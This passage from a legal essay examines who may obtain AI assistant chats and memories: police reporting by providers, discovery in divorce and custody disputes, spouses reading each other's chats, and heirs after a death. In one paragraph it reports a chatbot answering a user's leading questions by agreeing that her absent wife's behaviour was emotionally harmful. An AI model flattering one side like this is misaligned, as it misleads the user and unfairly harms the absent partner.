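The police may not need a search if the company contacts them first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what users write, using AI models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files. When they flag a conversation, a trained employee reads it and the surrounding messages, and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If the company finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

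If the Stored Communications Act covers OpenAI, its emergency exception lets the company disclose the contents of conversations to the government when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require the company to report anything. It fits a threat to shoot someone tonight better than a vague plan that a user has discussed for months. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a company is even freer to volunteer what it finds.

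The rules are different for child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires online providers to report to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. The law doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 times the number of government requests it received for content.

OpenAI doesn't publish a similar figure for threats of violence, and a spokesperson declined to give one to Waldvogel and De Vynck. Its statistics on emergency requests don't include this figure, because they count only the times the authorities approached OpenAI.

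### A conviction in Florida

In May 2026 the FBI passed a report from OpenAI to police in Palm Beach County, Florida. Since March, a user had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. According to a police affidavit, he described a plan to wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and then shoot her. He also said he planned to harm himself.

The police used the information to identify the woman. They learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup, including one that said "Cant wait to smell you". They arrested him that month for stalking and making electronic threats. In August he pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation.

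This is the best public evidence that reporting can protect someone. The texts show he was already harassing a real person, so the police didn't have to rely on what he told a chatbot. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. Because of his plea, no court had to decide whether describing a plan to a chatbot counts as a threat when the intended victim will never see the conversation.

OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI alerted the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him.

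### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Reviewers banned the account for violating the company's rules on violence, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. The user killed eight people in February 2026.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account despite the ban.

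O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. OpenAI may therefore have relaxed them before the attack without rechecking the accounts it had already banned. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would review its old cases, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit.

It is much less certain that a report in June would have prevented the killings. The police already knew of concerns about the shooter's mental health, and had seized guns from the home and then returned them to their owner. A report could have given them a reason to look again. Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and victims' families have sued OpenAI. Those lawsuits may show whether courts will give AI companies a duty like the one *Tarasoff* gave therapists.

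### New duties to report

Canada's government responded with Bill C-34, which Parliament has not yet passed. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Companies would also have to tell the commission what criteria, if any, they use for notifying the police, how often they did so, and in what circumstances. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

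The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious bodily harm to another person. This standard is broader than OpenAI's because a suspected risk does not have to be credible or imminent. The commission could narrow it, since the commission must consider privacy and free expression under the bill.

British Columbia's attorney general wanted a stronger law, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes the opposite complaint, that companies will take the disclosure rules as encouragement to give police private chats that would otherwise require a judge's authorisation. That seems likely, because companies risk another Tumbler Ridge if they report too little and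 may never hear from the people they expose by reporting too much. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee planned at least sixteen hours of hearings on the bill, starting in mid-November.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service for its users' prompts, as *Between Search and Platform* argues, OpenAI has this duty there. California and New York laws on companion chatbots require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but don't require reports to the police.

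### Lives saved and false alarms

Even very accurate software would flag mostly harmless people, because so few users are planning violence. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Its software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless people and reported everyone else to the police, about half of the people reported would still be harmless.

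A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police found he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. Threats are harder to judge than photographs. If Ruth writes at three in the morning that she could kill her landlord, a reviewer has to decide whether she means it. If she is only having a panic attack, a mistaken report could send armed officers to her home.

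Reviewers can also err by being too lenient. In a 2026 lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's safety system deactivated the account of a man who was stalking her, and that employees restored it.

Reporting may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some whom the assistant might have calmed or sent to a doctor. Al-Sibai describes an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, though anger online doesn't show that people confide less. When someone makes a specific threat against an identifiable person, the danger to that person should come first.

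Keeping the number of reports secret is harder to justify. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness rather than a legal duty to report, and the evidence so far supports him. The Florida case is public because it ended in a conviction. If a report sent officers to the home of a novelist who posed no danger, the public would probably never learn of it. Companies should publish how many users they report and, where the police will tell them, how many of those reports proved justified. They should also send the police only the conversations that show the danger, and leave them to get a warrant for the rest of the user's memory.

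### When a company acts for the state

A company that scans its users' chats for its own reasons doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment, but it can if it acts as the government's agent. To decide whether a company was an agent, courts generally ask how far the government encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company was pursuing its own interests or trying to help the police.

The 2022 appeals court ruling that allowed preservation letters also held that Yahoo had not acted for the government when it investigated child exploitation on its service and reported what it found. The court reasoned that Yahoo had business reasons to keep users who exploited children off its service, and that the law required it to report abuse but not to search for it. OpenAI could make the same argument about violence, since it was already scanning chats when it banned the Tumbler Ridge account,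 months before any minister complained.

Government pressure can still turn a private search into a government search, even when no law requires the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol but did not require it. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied anyway, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them, and claimed a right to the results.

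Canadian ministers came close to this kind of pressure. The Logic reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI the government would make changes itself if they were "not forthcoming very quickly". Canadian ministers are bound by Canada's Charter rather than American constitutional law, but the Charter also bans unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection from such searches among the rights the bill may affect. Under the bill, companies need not proactively search for harmful content, except possibly to block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

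Florida has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation after a shooting at a state university. A general demand for safer products probably wouldn't make OpenAI the state's agent, but an official telling it which users or beliefs to look for would come much closer to doing so. If a detective in the thallium case phoned the provider and asked it to check everyone's chats, the search would almost certainly count as the government's and need a warrant.

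Even when a company acts on its own, its report doesn't let the police read all of a person's conversations. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. If an OpenAI reviewer read three of Ruth's conversations and sent them to the police, officers could read those three without a warrant, but not the rest of her five years of conversations. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant when software flags a file and no employee opens it. One held in 2021 that police needed a warrant to look at images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because nobody at Google had viewed them. By that reasoning, police would also need a warrant to open a chat that only software had scanned.

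## What happens to assistant memories in a divorce or custody dispute?

A divorcing spouse can usually obtain the relevant parts of the other spouse's assistant memory through discovery, just as a landlord can in a dispute with a tenant. But family judges look into more of a person's life than most courts do, and the spouse seeking the memory often shares the user's home, laptop and passwords. Much of the memory may also be about that spouse.

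Suppose Ruth tells her husband, Daniel, that she wants a divorce. They have two children, and the younger, Joe, is nine. Each parent wants the children to live with them. Daniel knows that Ruth has talked to an assistant most nights for years, and he wants to read what she wrote.

### Money, conduct and parenting

Daniel can most easily justify requesting the financial material. Divorcing spouses generally have to disclose what they own, and the bank statements Ruth uploaded may show an account missing from her list. Her questions could matter too. Weinberger Law Group's *Divorcing?* warns that asking ChatGPT how to hide a bank account, even idly, could become evidence of bad faith. Divorce.law, a legal marketing site, calls a dated prompt showing intent to hide money "strong evidence" in New York. That is true only if the prompt really shows intent, and Ruth may have asked how people hide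 money because she suspected Daniel of doing it. The question would hurt her case much more if she moved $10,000 the following week.

An affair usually matters less than a spouse expects, because every state allows divorce without proof of fault. Courts in some states still consider an affair when they decide alimony.

Judges decide custody based on the child's best interests, and a lawyer can argue that almost anything about a parent affects those interests. Daniel's lawyer would want the line in Ruth's memory summary about drinking when she can't sleep. The judge should care more about whether Ruth then drove Joe to school than about the drinking itself. Similarly, Divorce.law says that in California a parent's relationship with an AI becomes relevant only if it led to neglect, such as leaving children unsupervised.

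The transcripts may also show that Ruth arranged nearly all of Joe's medical appointments. She would do better to prove this with the clinic's records, because the hearsay rule limits her use of her own chats.

### What family courts have decided so far

Published family court decisions that depend on chatbot records are very hard to find. Most divorces settle, and courts often keep the files closed. But chatbot records are probably common in these disputes. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said chatbots had helped end their relationships. Nearly all were divorcing, many with bitter custody disputes. She also reviewed chat logs and court records.

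The reported cases mostly concern how people used AI. In a custody case in India, a mother said her husband's heavy reliance on ChatGPT had contributed to their marital problems, according to Live Law's *In Custody Case Before Gujarat High Court Mother Alleges Father's Excessive ChatGPT* (2026). The court left their daughter with her. An English case, *M v F* (2026), is closer to the problem of memory summaries. The family lawyer julia507 reports second-hand in the blog *AI in the family courts* that lawyers questioned a witness at length about how AI had helped prepare a witness statement, and that the judge still wasn't clear about the process afterwards. Ruth would have the same difficulty if someone asked her how the software had concluded that she drinks.

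American family lawyers have relied mainly on *Heppner*, a ruling on reports a defendant made with Claude. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* applies it to divorce and custody. JD Supra's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* treats every chat about a legal issue outside the lawyer-client relationship as a potential exhibit. Such caution is sensible for Ruth, though most civil rulings on work product have been more protective than *Heppner*.

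### Narrowing the request

Daniel's lawyer might first ask for everything Ruth has told an AI about her husband, her children, her health or her money, which covers most of her life. Her lawyer could offer only the conversations from the 18 months before the separation that concern undisclosed assets, drinking while the children were in her care, or plans to move away with them.

In *Assini*, the New York case about a subpoena to OpenAI, the defendant asked for similar limits in case he could not block the subpoena. He wanted it to cover only material tied to a specific statement, date, recipient and issue. Fischer blocked the whole subpoena, so did not need these limits, but Ruth's lawyer could borrow the wording.

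Judges have sometimes been much less careful with social media. In *Gallion v. Gallion* (2011), a Connecticut judge ordered the lawyers for a divorcing couple to exchange their clients' Facebook and dating-site passwords, but not to give either spouse the other's. A similar order for Ruth's assistant would expose five years of conversations and let Daniel's lawyer question the software about her. A judge should instead order her to export the relevant conversations.

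Decisions about therapy records offer a better model. Maryland's highest court held in *Laznovsky v. Laznovsky* (2000) that parents do not give up the privilege for their psychiatric records merely by claiming to be fit for custody. In *Kinsella v. Kinsella* (1997), New Jersey's highest court told judges to look first to independent evaluations of the parents, and to read therapy records privately before releasing any of them. Ruth's chats don't have this privilege, but a judge could follow the same steps in the same order under the ordinary rules on relevance and burden. If a psychologist can assess Ruth's drinking by interviewing the family, Daniel has less need to see her chats, which also describe her panic attacks.

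Private review works less well in custody cases because they rarely have a jury. The judge who reads Ruth's chats to decide what to exclude will usually also decide where Joe lives, and can't easily forget a cruel remark about Daniel. Another judge or a neutral lawyer should do the reading when the court can afford it. The court should also keep the excluded material, including unsupported guesses in the memory summary, from any psychologist it appoints. Otherwise the psychologist could base a recommendation on a guess the court had excluded.

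A protective order can limit who sees the rest. Daniel will probably need to read some of it to instruct his lawyer, so the order should forbid him to copy it, post it or show it to the children.

### When Daniel looks for himself

Many spouses look through a partner's AI chats themselves instead of waiting for legal discovery. In *The New Relationship Minefield*, Haupt (2026) asked therapists how to handle painful secrets that people find in their partners' AI chats. *아내가 AI와 대화한 목록 보고 충격...불륜 알았습니다* (김, 2026) reports on a South Korean radio programme that discussed a man whose wife suddenly asked for a divorce after 16 years of marriage. He then found signs of an affair in her chatbot history, and one question raised on the programme was whether the history could serve as evidence.

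In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the spouse gained access. Daniel's legal position is strongest if he opens the archive Ruth exported to their shared laptop. In *White v. White* (2001), a wife in New Jersey found her husband's emails on the hard drive of the family computer. The judge held that she had not broken the state's wiretap law or invaded his privacy, partly because the whole family used the computer and the room it was in. Ruth would have a better argument if she had protected the archive with a password.

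Logging in to her live account is riskier. In *Miller v. Meyers* (2011), a federal court in Arkansas held a man liable under the Stored Communications Act after he used keystroke-recording software to get his wife's passwords and read her email. Section 2701 of the Act protects messages in a communication service's electronic storage, but courts disagree about what that includes. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), South Carolina's highest court held that it did not cover a husband's opened emails, which a relative of his wife had reached by guessing his security answers. In *Hately v. Watts* (2019), the federal appeals court for the region that includes South Carolina held that opened emails were protected.

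Section 2701 also may not cover Ruth's assistant, which looks more like a computing service than a communication service. The section does not mention computing services, so she might have to rely on other laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but a person suing under it usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses. Many states also have computer-crime laws, some of which are easier to use.

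Sharing a password doesn't settle whether Daniel had permission. If Ruth gave it to him years ago to look up a recipe, he could argue that she authorised him to use the account. That argument becomes very weak if she has since told him to stay out, or if she changed the password and he guessed the new one.

The federal Wiretap Act applies if Daniel captures conversations as they happen. In *Epstein v. Epstein* (2016), a husband alleged that his wife had secretly set his email to forward messages to her. A federal appeals court let his claim against her go ahead, but not the one against her lawyer. Spyware that copies Ruth's chats while she types would raise the same issue.

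A judge may admit what Daniel found even if he broke the law to get it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private individuals like him, and the Wiretap Act's ban on using intercepted evidence covers spoken communications but not typed ones. If Daniel secretly recorded Ruth talking aloud to the assistant, the Act would probably keep the recording out of court, but it would not exclude a copy of the same words if she had typed them. State judges can sometimes exclude typed messages themselves. In *O'Brien v. O'Brien* (2005), a Florida wife had installed spyware that captured her husband's online chats with another woman. The state's exclusion rule did not mention electronic messages, but the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the chats.

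Daniel's lawyer has to be careful too. In 2016 Missouri's highest court suspended a divorce lawyer whose client had gone into his wife's email and brought the lawyer material that included her lawyer's list of questions for trial. Ruth's account contains a letter from her lawyer and her thoughts about it, so Daniel's lawyer could face similar discipline for accepting a full copy from him.

English law gives spouses clearer protection from each other. In *Tchenguiz v Imerman* (2010), a wife's brother had copied many of her husband's files from a shared office computer system because he feared the husband would hide assets. The Court of Appeal held that spouses can keep information confidential even from each other, and it made the wife's side return the files. The wife had to rely on her husband's duty to disclose his finances fully. This is a better rule for assistant memory than one that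 lets Daniel look before arguing that he is entitled to, though it works only if courts punish spouses who fail to disclose.

### When one partner controls the other

Suppose Daniel had been violent, and Ruth used the assistant to plan how to leave. The assistant's memory might contain the name of a shelter, the date she meant to go and the friend who was holding her passport. Daniel could ask the assistant what she was doing on Friday without having to find the right conversation.

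Deleting the conversations could protect her from Daniel, but it could also destroy her best record of the abuse and breach her duty to preserve evidence. It is safer to first send a copy to a lawyer or a domestic violence service from a device he has never used, and then clear the account. She should get advice on timing, because a sudden password change may warn him that she is leaving.

Courts can treat reading a former partner's private messages as abuse. In *In re Marriage of Nadkarni* (2009), a woman said her former husband had read her private emails and used them in their custody dispute. A California appeals court held that this could justify a domestic violence restraining order. A judge could similarly order someone not to read or question a former partner's AI assistant. An abuser can also use discovery to control a former partner, so a judge who sees evidence of violence should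 remove addresses, travel plans and the names of helpers from the assistant's records before the alleged abuser receives them.

The victim may also need the other person's chats. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs within days. The lawyers could then look for threats without the two exchanging private material directly.

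### Is a companion like a spouse?

American law has two marital privileges. One lets a person refuse to testify against a spouse in a criminal case. The other protects what spouses tell each other in confidence. Neither covers what a person tells an AI assistant, because the assistant isn't a spouse.

Using the assistant to write to Daniel wouldn't help. In *Wolfle v. United States* (1934), a man had dictated a letter to his wife to a stenographer. The Supreme Court let the stenographer testify about it because he had revealed the contents to someone outside the marriage. A court could treat an AI provider the same way, though drafting software is also rather like a typewriter. This hardly matters in the divorce itself, because most states lift the marital communications privilege when spouses sue each other.

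Cheong uses an invented custody dispute to test the case for protecting an AI companion's records. Brad, a novelist who has lived for decades with a superintelligent companion named Amer, has adopted his orphaned nephew. The boy's grandparents sue for custody and demand Amer's 28 years of records. Other customers of the company that provides Amer argue that disclosure would be no different from forcing a spouse to testify. Brad fears that strangers will read his private grief and resentment as cruelty. Cheong concludes that the records may deserve protection because they are so sensitive, whether or not the law recognises the relationship as a marriage.

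That is a stronger argument than the comparison with marriage. Forcing a wife to testify against her husband can damage their relationship and puts her in a painful position. Producing a file doesn't put an AI companion in that position, as far as anyone now knows. How long someone has used a companion is also a poor test, because a person can reveal more in one terrible month than in ten years of small talk.

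But sensitivity alone can't justify withholding every record in a case about a child. If Brad had repeatedly described hitting the boy, the judge would need to know. Marital privilege commonly doesn't apply when a spouse is accused of harming a child. A judge who reads the records first could still keep Brad's dark thoughts about his dead brother private.

### The people who never agreed

Daniel never accepted the assistant's terms of service, but he and the children appear throughout its memory. One father told Harrison Dupré that his ten-year-old son had heard the couple arguing and texted them, "please don't get a divorce". The mother pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked it to write the reply.

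A description of an absent person can also grow more hostile over many conversations. Harrison Dupré obtained a recording in which a woman, driving with her wife and their two small children, asked ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about the marriage. It told her that most marriage therapists would probably find her wife's behaviour unfair and emotionally harmful. If an assistant saved that judgement, a later reader might mistake it for an independent assessment, even though it was based on one angry person's account. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of these relationships may really have been bad, and the interviews mostly give the other partner's side.

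A judge should therefore give almost no weight to an entry such as "husband is emotionally abusive" as evidence of how Daniel behaved. Ruth can testify about what he did, and he can dispute her account. Her transcripts may still show when she first described an incident, which could help if he accuses her of inventing it for the divorce.

Daniel has few rights over these entries outside the lawsuit. California's privacy law lets people see, correct and delete data that many companies hold about them, but it exempts household data from those rights. European and British data protection law gives him more rights in principle. He could ask the provider for personal data about him, but the provider must also protect Ruth's rights, and may be unable to tell which mentions of a Daniel in its users' chats refer to him. It should normally refuse to give him her conversations, because otherwise an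 abusive husband could use a privacy request to find out what his wife had said about him.

Children need more protection because both parents may want to use their words. If a child told the assistant that he was afraid of his father, the court should ask someone trained to talk to children to follow up, and neither parent should question him about the transcript. Federal appeals courts have sometimes let a parent consent to a recording on a child's behalf if the parent reasonably believes it serves the child's interests, but a parent seeking an advantage in a custody case will easily believe that it does.

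In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington warns that a companion that listens and records at home could also expose families to more surveillance by child protection agencies. She cites research finding that 37.5% of American children, and 53% of Black children, go through an investigation. An agency worried about Joe could seek the same records as Daniel, and a remark Ruth made during one bad night could then be used in an investigation as well as in the divorce.

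### The assistant in the kitchen

Suppose the family also has a voice assistant in the kitchen, on an account in Daniel's name. It stores the family calendar, details of Joe's asthma medication and things all four of them have said. When Ruth moves out, Daniel can still read the memory, delete it or cancel the account.

Workplaces already give one person this kind of power. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* notes that employers manage corporate accounts and that Anthropic offers some administrators tools to see chats and files. Employees may expect this, but Ruth had less reason to think that after they separated, Daniel would have the record of a question she asked while cooking.

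If the Stored Communications Act treats the provider as a computing service, Daniel's consent as the subscriber may be enough to let it disclose what Ruth said, but that doesn't mean he should own her words. Early in the case, a judge could order Daniel to preserve a complete copy with a neutral person, disconnect Ruth's phone and calendar, and stop asking the assistant about her. The memory is easy to copy and divide, so both parents should receive the entries they need to care for the children, such as Joe's dosage and school dates, and each could take their own private entries. Once the case and any appeals are over, the provider should delete what remains about Ruth from Daniel's account.

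Someone escaping abuse can't wait for a judge to work this out. The Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets a survivor separate a phone line from an abuser's shared mobile plan without the abuser's agreement, normally within two business days, but it doesn't cover AI assistants. A similar rule for household accounts would let Ruth cut off access to her devices and her part of the memory on the day she left, while a preserved copy stayed available to the court.

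## Who may read assistant memories after a death?

An American executor can ask the provider for a dead user's chats, but the provider usually doesn't have to hand them over unless the user agreed in advance or a court orders it. German law, by contrast, lets heirs take over an account much as they would inherit letters. In either country, relatives who can unlock the dead person's phone might read everything before a provider or a judge is involved.

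The law on who may read a dead person's assistant memories developed around email. It depends heavily on the *personal representative*, the executor or administrator who legally acts for the dead person's estate. A will names an executor, and a court appoints an administrator if there is no will.

### John Ajemian's email

John Ajemian was 43 when he died in a bicycle accident in August 2006. He left no will and no instructions about his Yahoo email account. His brother Robert said he had set up the account for John but had forgotten the password. Robert and their sister Marianne became John's personal representatives and asked Yahoo for his messages. After they got a court order, Yahoo told them who had written to John and when, but refused to show them the messages. They sued in 2009.

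Yahoo argued that the Stored Communications Act barred it from disclosing a dead user's messages. The Act allows disclosure with the user's "lawful consent", which Yahoo said only a living user could give. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2017), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed. It reasoned that personal representatives already consent to many things for the dead, such as the release of medical records or a police search of their property, and that Congress had required "express consent" in other laws but not in this one. The court added that Yahoo's reading would have created a kind of property that no executor could collect, although Congress gave no sign in 1986 that it meant to change the law of estates.

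The siblings lost a second argument, that they were John's "agents" under the Act. An agent acts under the control of the person represented, but the probate court controlled the siblings.

The ruling still did not get the siblings the emails, because the court held only that federal law allowed Yahoo to disclose them. Yahoo also relied on its terms of service, which said it could close an account and discard the contents "in its sole discretion". The court sent that issue back to the trial judge because nobody had established whether John had agreed to the terms. Chief Justice Ralph Gants would have ordered Yahoo to hand over the emails at once. He thought the siblings, who had by then been in court for eight years, "should not have to spend a penny more". He pointed out that the same terms disclaimed any ownership of users' content, and that a company can't destroy messages once somebody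 has sued to get them.

Yahoo's successor, Oath Holdings (2018), asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, but the justices declined. Mahony (2019), in *Postmortem Email Privacy?*, thought the siblings would probably win on the terms of service too.

*Ajemian* is a sensible reading of the word "lawful", but it barely addresses what John would have wanted. The answer would be the same whether someone used the account for bank statements or love letters. This gap between what is lawful and what the person wanted matters more for an assistant, because bank statements and confessions may be in the same conversation.

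An earlier case shows why a provider's freedom to refuse can matter. A young woman died in a fall from a twelfth-floor window, and the police apparently concluded that she had killed herself. Her parents doubted it and wanted her Facebook account as evidence of her state of mind. In 2012 a federal judge in California blocked their subpoena under the rule against civil subpoenas for the contents of communications, but noted that Facebook could decide on its own that the parents were entitled to consent for her. Her parents could at least ask her friends for copies of messages, which would not have been possible if she had confided only in an assistant.

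### A will, an account and no legacy tool

Most states have passed a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that ranks the places where a user might have left instructions.

New Mexico's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* gives first priority to instructions left through an *online tool*, a service in which the user tells the company, in an agreement separate from the terms of service, who may or may not have the data. These instructions override a will if the user can change them at any time. Instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record come next. The terms of service govern only if the user left no instructions in either place.

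The model act treats the contents of communications more strictly than other data. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2019), a personal representative can normally get other digital assets unless the user prohibited it, but needs the user's consent or a court's direction to get the contents of communications. The representative must also send the provider a death certificate and proof of appointment, and the provider may ask for evidence linking the dead person to the account.

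Ruth's father, Arthur, was a widower who talked to an assistant most evenings for the last three years of his life, about his investments, heart medication, late wife and children. His will leaves everything equally to Ruth and her brother Neil, and makes Neil the executor, with power to manage "all my property, including digital assets". The assistant has no setting for what happens after a death.

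Without an online tool, Neil has to rely on the will. Its wording probably covers a folder of photographs, but a right to manage digital assets doesn't clearly include consent to read private messages, so the provider could fairly refuse to release the chats. A sentence saying that Neil may receive the contents of Arthur's electronic communications would have solved most of the problem. Since the will has no such sentence, Neil would have to persuade a probate judge that he needs the chats, for instance to find an investment account that Arthur mentioned only to the assistant.

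Arthur may also have consented inside the chats. If he typed that he wanted Ruth to read them after his death, the message might count as an "other record" of his wishes, since the act covers electronic records. But nobody can find the message without opening the account. A judge could order the provider to search for such a statement and produce only that.

All this applies only if the chats count as "contents" under the model act, which depends on whether the provider fits one of the Stored Communications Act's two categories. If courts decide that AI companies fit neither, Arthur's chats are ordinary digital assets, and Neil can have them unless Arthur objected.

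The memory summary raises a similar problem, because the model act's definition of contents refers to something "sent or received by a user", and Arthur neither sent nor received the summary. Under a narrow reading, Neil could get a summary of three years of confidences more easily than the transcript of a single evening's conversation. Courts should treat the summary as contents here, just as they should when the government requests one.

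The summary is also less reliable after a death. If the software keeps updating a dormant account as dates pass, it could record a trip to Lisbon that Arthur had planned as one he took, three weeks after his funeral. A careful executor would ask for the version nearest the date of death.

Neil can most easily read the memories through Arthur's laptop. Under the model act, a representative with authority over a dead person's belongings may open files stored on them without breaking computer-crime laws, so Neil can read an exported archive. It is less clear that he may use the saved password to enter the live account, because the provider's terms still govern that.

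### Parents as heirs in Germany

In 2012 an underground train in Berlin hit and killed a fifteen-year-old girl. Her parents wanted to know whether her death was suicide, and the driver was seeking compensation for his distress. Her mother had the password to the girl's Facebook account, but someone had reported the death and Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page that nobody could log in to.

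Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the parents in July 2018. Under German law, heirs inherit contracts along with property, and the court saw no reason to exempt the girl's contract with Facebook. Heirs also inherit diaries and private letters, so the court would not give digital content more protection. An appeals court had worried about the privacy of the girl's friends. The Federal Court answered that people who message an account can expect Facebook to deliver the message to that account but can't be certain who will read it.

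That answer works less well for an assistant. No friend sent messages to Arthur's account, so his heirs would not betray a correspondent's confidence by reading it. But the people he described, such as Ruth and her husband, never chose to write anything there, so they did not take the kind of risk the court had in mind.

To comply, Facebook gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court held that this was not enough and that the parents were entitled to browse the account as their daughter had, but not to post from it. For an assistant, the ruling would probably let heirs read the chat history and the memory page. Asking the assistant what Arthur thought of Neil would go further, because it would create a new conversation in Arthur's account. A read-only copy of the account would satisfy the German rule without allowing new conversations.

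### Data protection stops at death

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people, but it lets each country make its own rules for them, and these vary a good deal.

| Country | If the user left no instructions | Can the user prevent access? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Heirs take over the account | Probably, through a will |
| France | Heirs can get what they need to settle the estate, and data resembling family keepsakes | Yes, through directives made in life |
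| Italy | Relatives can get access for family reasons that deserve protection | Yes, in a specific written statement |
| Spain | Relatives and heirs can ask for access | Yes, except for information about property |
| United Kingdom | No general right of access | Does not arise |

In 2021, a judge in Milan applied the Italian rule and ordered Apple to help the parents of a young chef who had died in a car crash. They had asked for the photographs, videos and recipes in his iCloud account because they wanted to keep something of their son. That reason is valid under Italian law but does not appear in the American model act.

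France's "family keepsakes" would be hard to separate from the rest of an assistant's memory. Arthur's stories about his wedding would qualify if anything does, but his account of a lump he hid from his children probably would not, and he may have told the assistant both in the same evening. Under the French and Italian approaches, someone at least has to ask why the family wants the material. The German approach doesn't require this, so it is simpler to apply but harsher on people who confided in an assistant because they could not confide in their family.

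### When a child dies in Britain

British data protection law also applies only to living people. Parliament has dealt separately with children who have died, after bereaved parents struggled for years to find out what their children had seen online. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged fourteen, but her inquest did not finish until 2022, partly because it took so long to get records from the social media companies. The coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

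Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a coroner can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information about a dead child's use of an online service. That power is little use if the company has already deleted the records, so the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets Ofcom order companies to preserve them while a coroner investigates. The information goes to the coroner, and parents see what becomes part of the inquest, which may be far less than a German parent would inherit.

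This is a good model for an assistant's records because it separates keeping the record from reading it, and lets someone with a specific question to answer read it. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users encounter one another's content, so a companion app that only holds private conversations between a child and a bot may fall outside it. Coroners have a separate power to demand documents, though they would have trouble enforcing it against a company in California.

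### Choosing a reader in advance

Apple and Google let users choose who can see their data after they die. An Apple user can name a *legacy contact*, who receives an access key and must later show Apple a death certificate. The contact can then see photographs, messages, notes, files and device backups, but not saved passwords or payment details. Access lasts for three years, after which Apple deletes the account.

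Google's Inactive Account Manager takes effect after an account has been inactive for a period the user chooses, from three to eighteen months, so nobody has to prove a death. Google then notifies up to ten people the user has chosen and gives them the kinds of data the user selected. The user can also have Google delete the account. Facebook gives a legacy contact less access. They can manage a memorial page but can't read private messages.

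At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika had no comparable setting. A user could export the chats and leave the file to somebody, but it would not include any later chats. OpenAI's terms have also allowed it to close free accounts after a year without use. The notice goes to the dead person's inbox, so a family that waits until it feels ready to read the chats may find them gone.

A tool for assistants would need to offer finer choices than Apple's or Google's tools do. Arthur might want Neil to see anything about money, Ruth to have the stories about her mother, and nobody to read the rest. Software that already labels memories by subject might be able to separate them this way, which sorting by file type can't do. It would make mistakes, so Arthur should be able to check its sorting while he is alive.

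He should also have a say in what his heirs do with the record, because permission to read three years of conversations doesn't include permission to build a chatbot that imitates him. Eugenia Kuyda, who later founded Replika, built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. An assistant's memory is much richer material for such an imitation than text messages.

### The murdered mother and the son's chats

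The hardest American dispute so far involves two dead people with opposite claims on one set of chats. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg had spent months talking to ChatGPT and had posted some of the conversations on social media.

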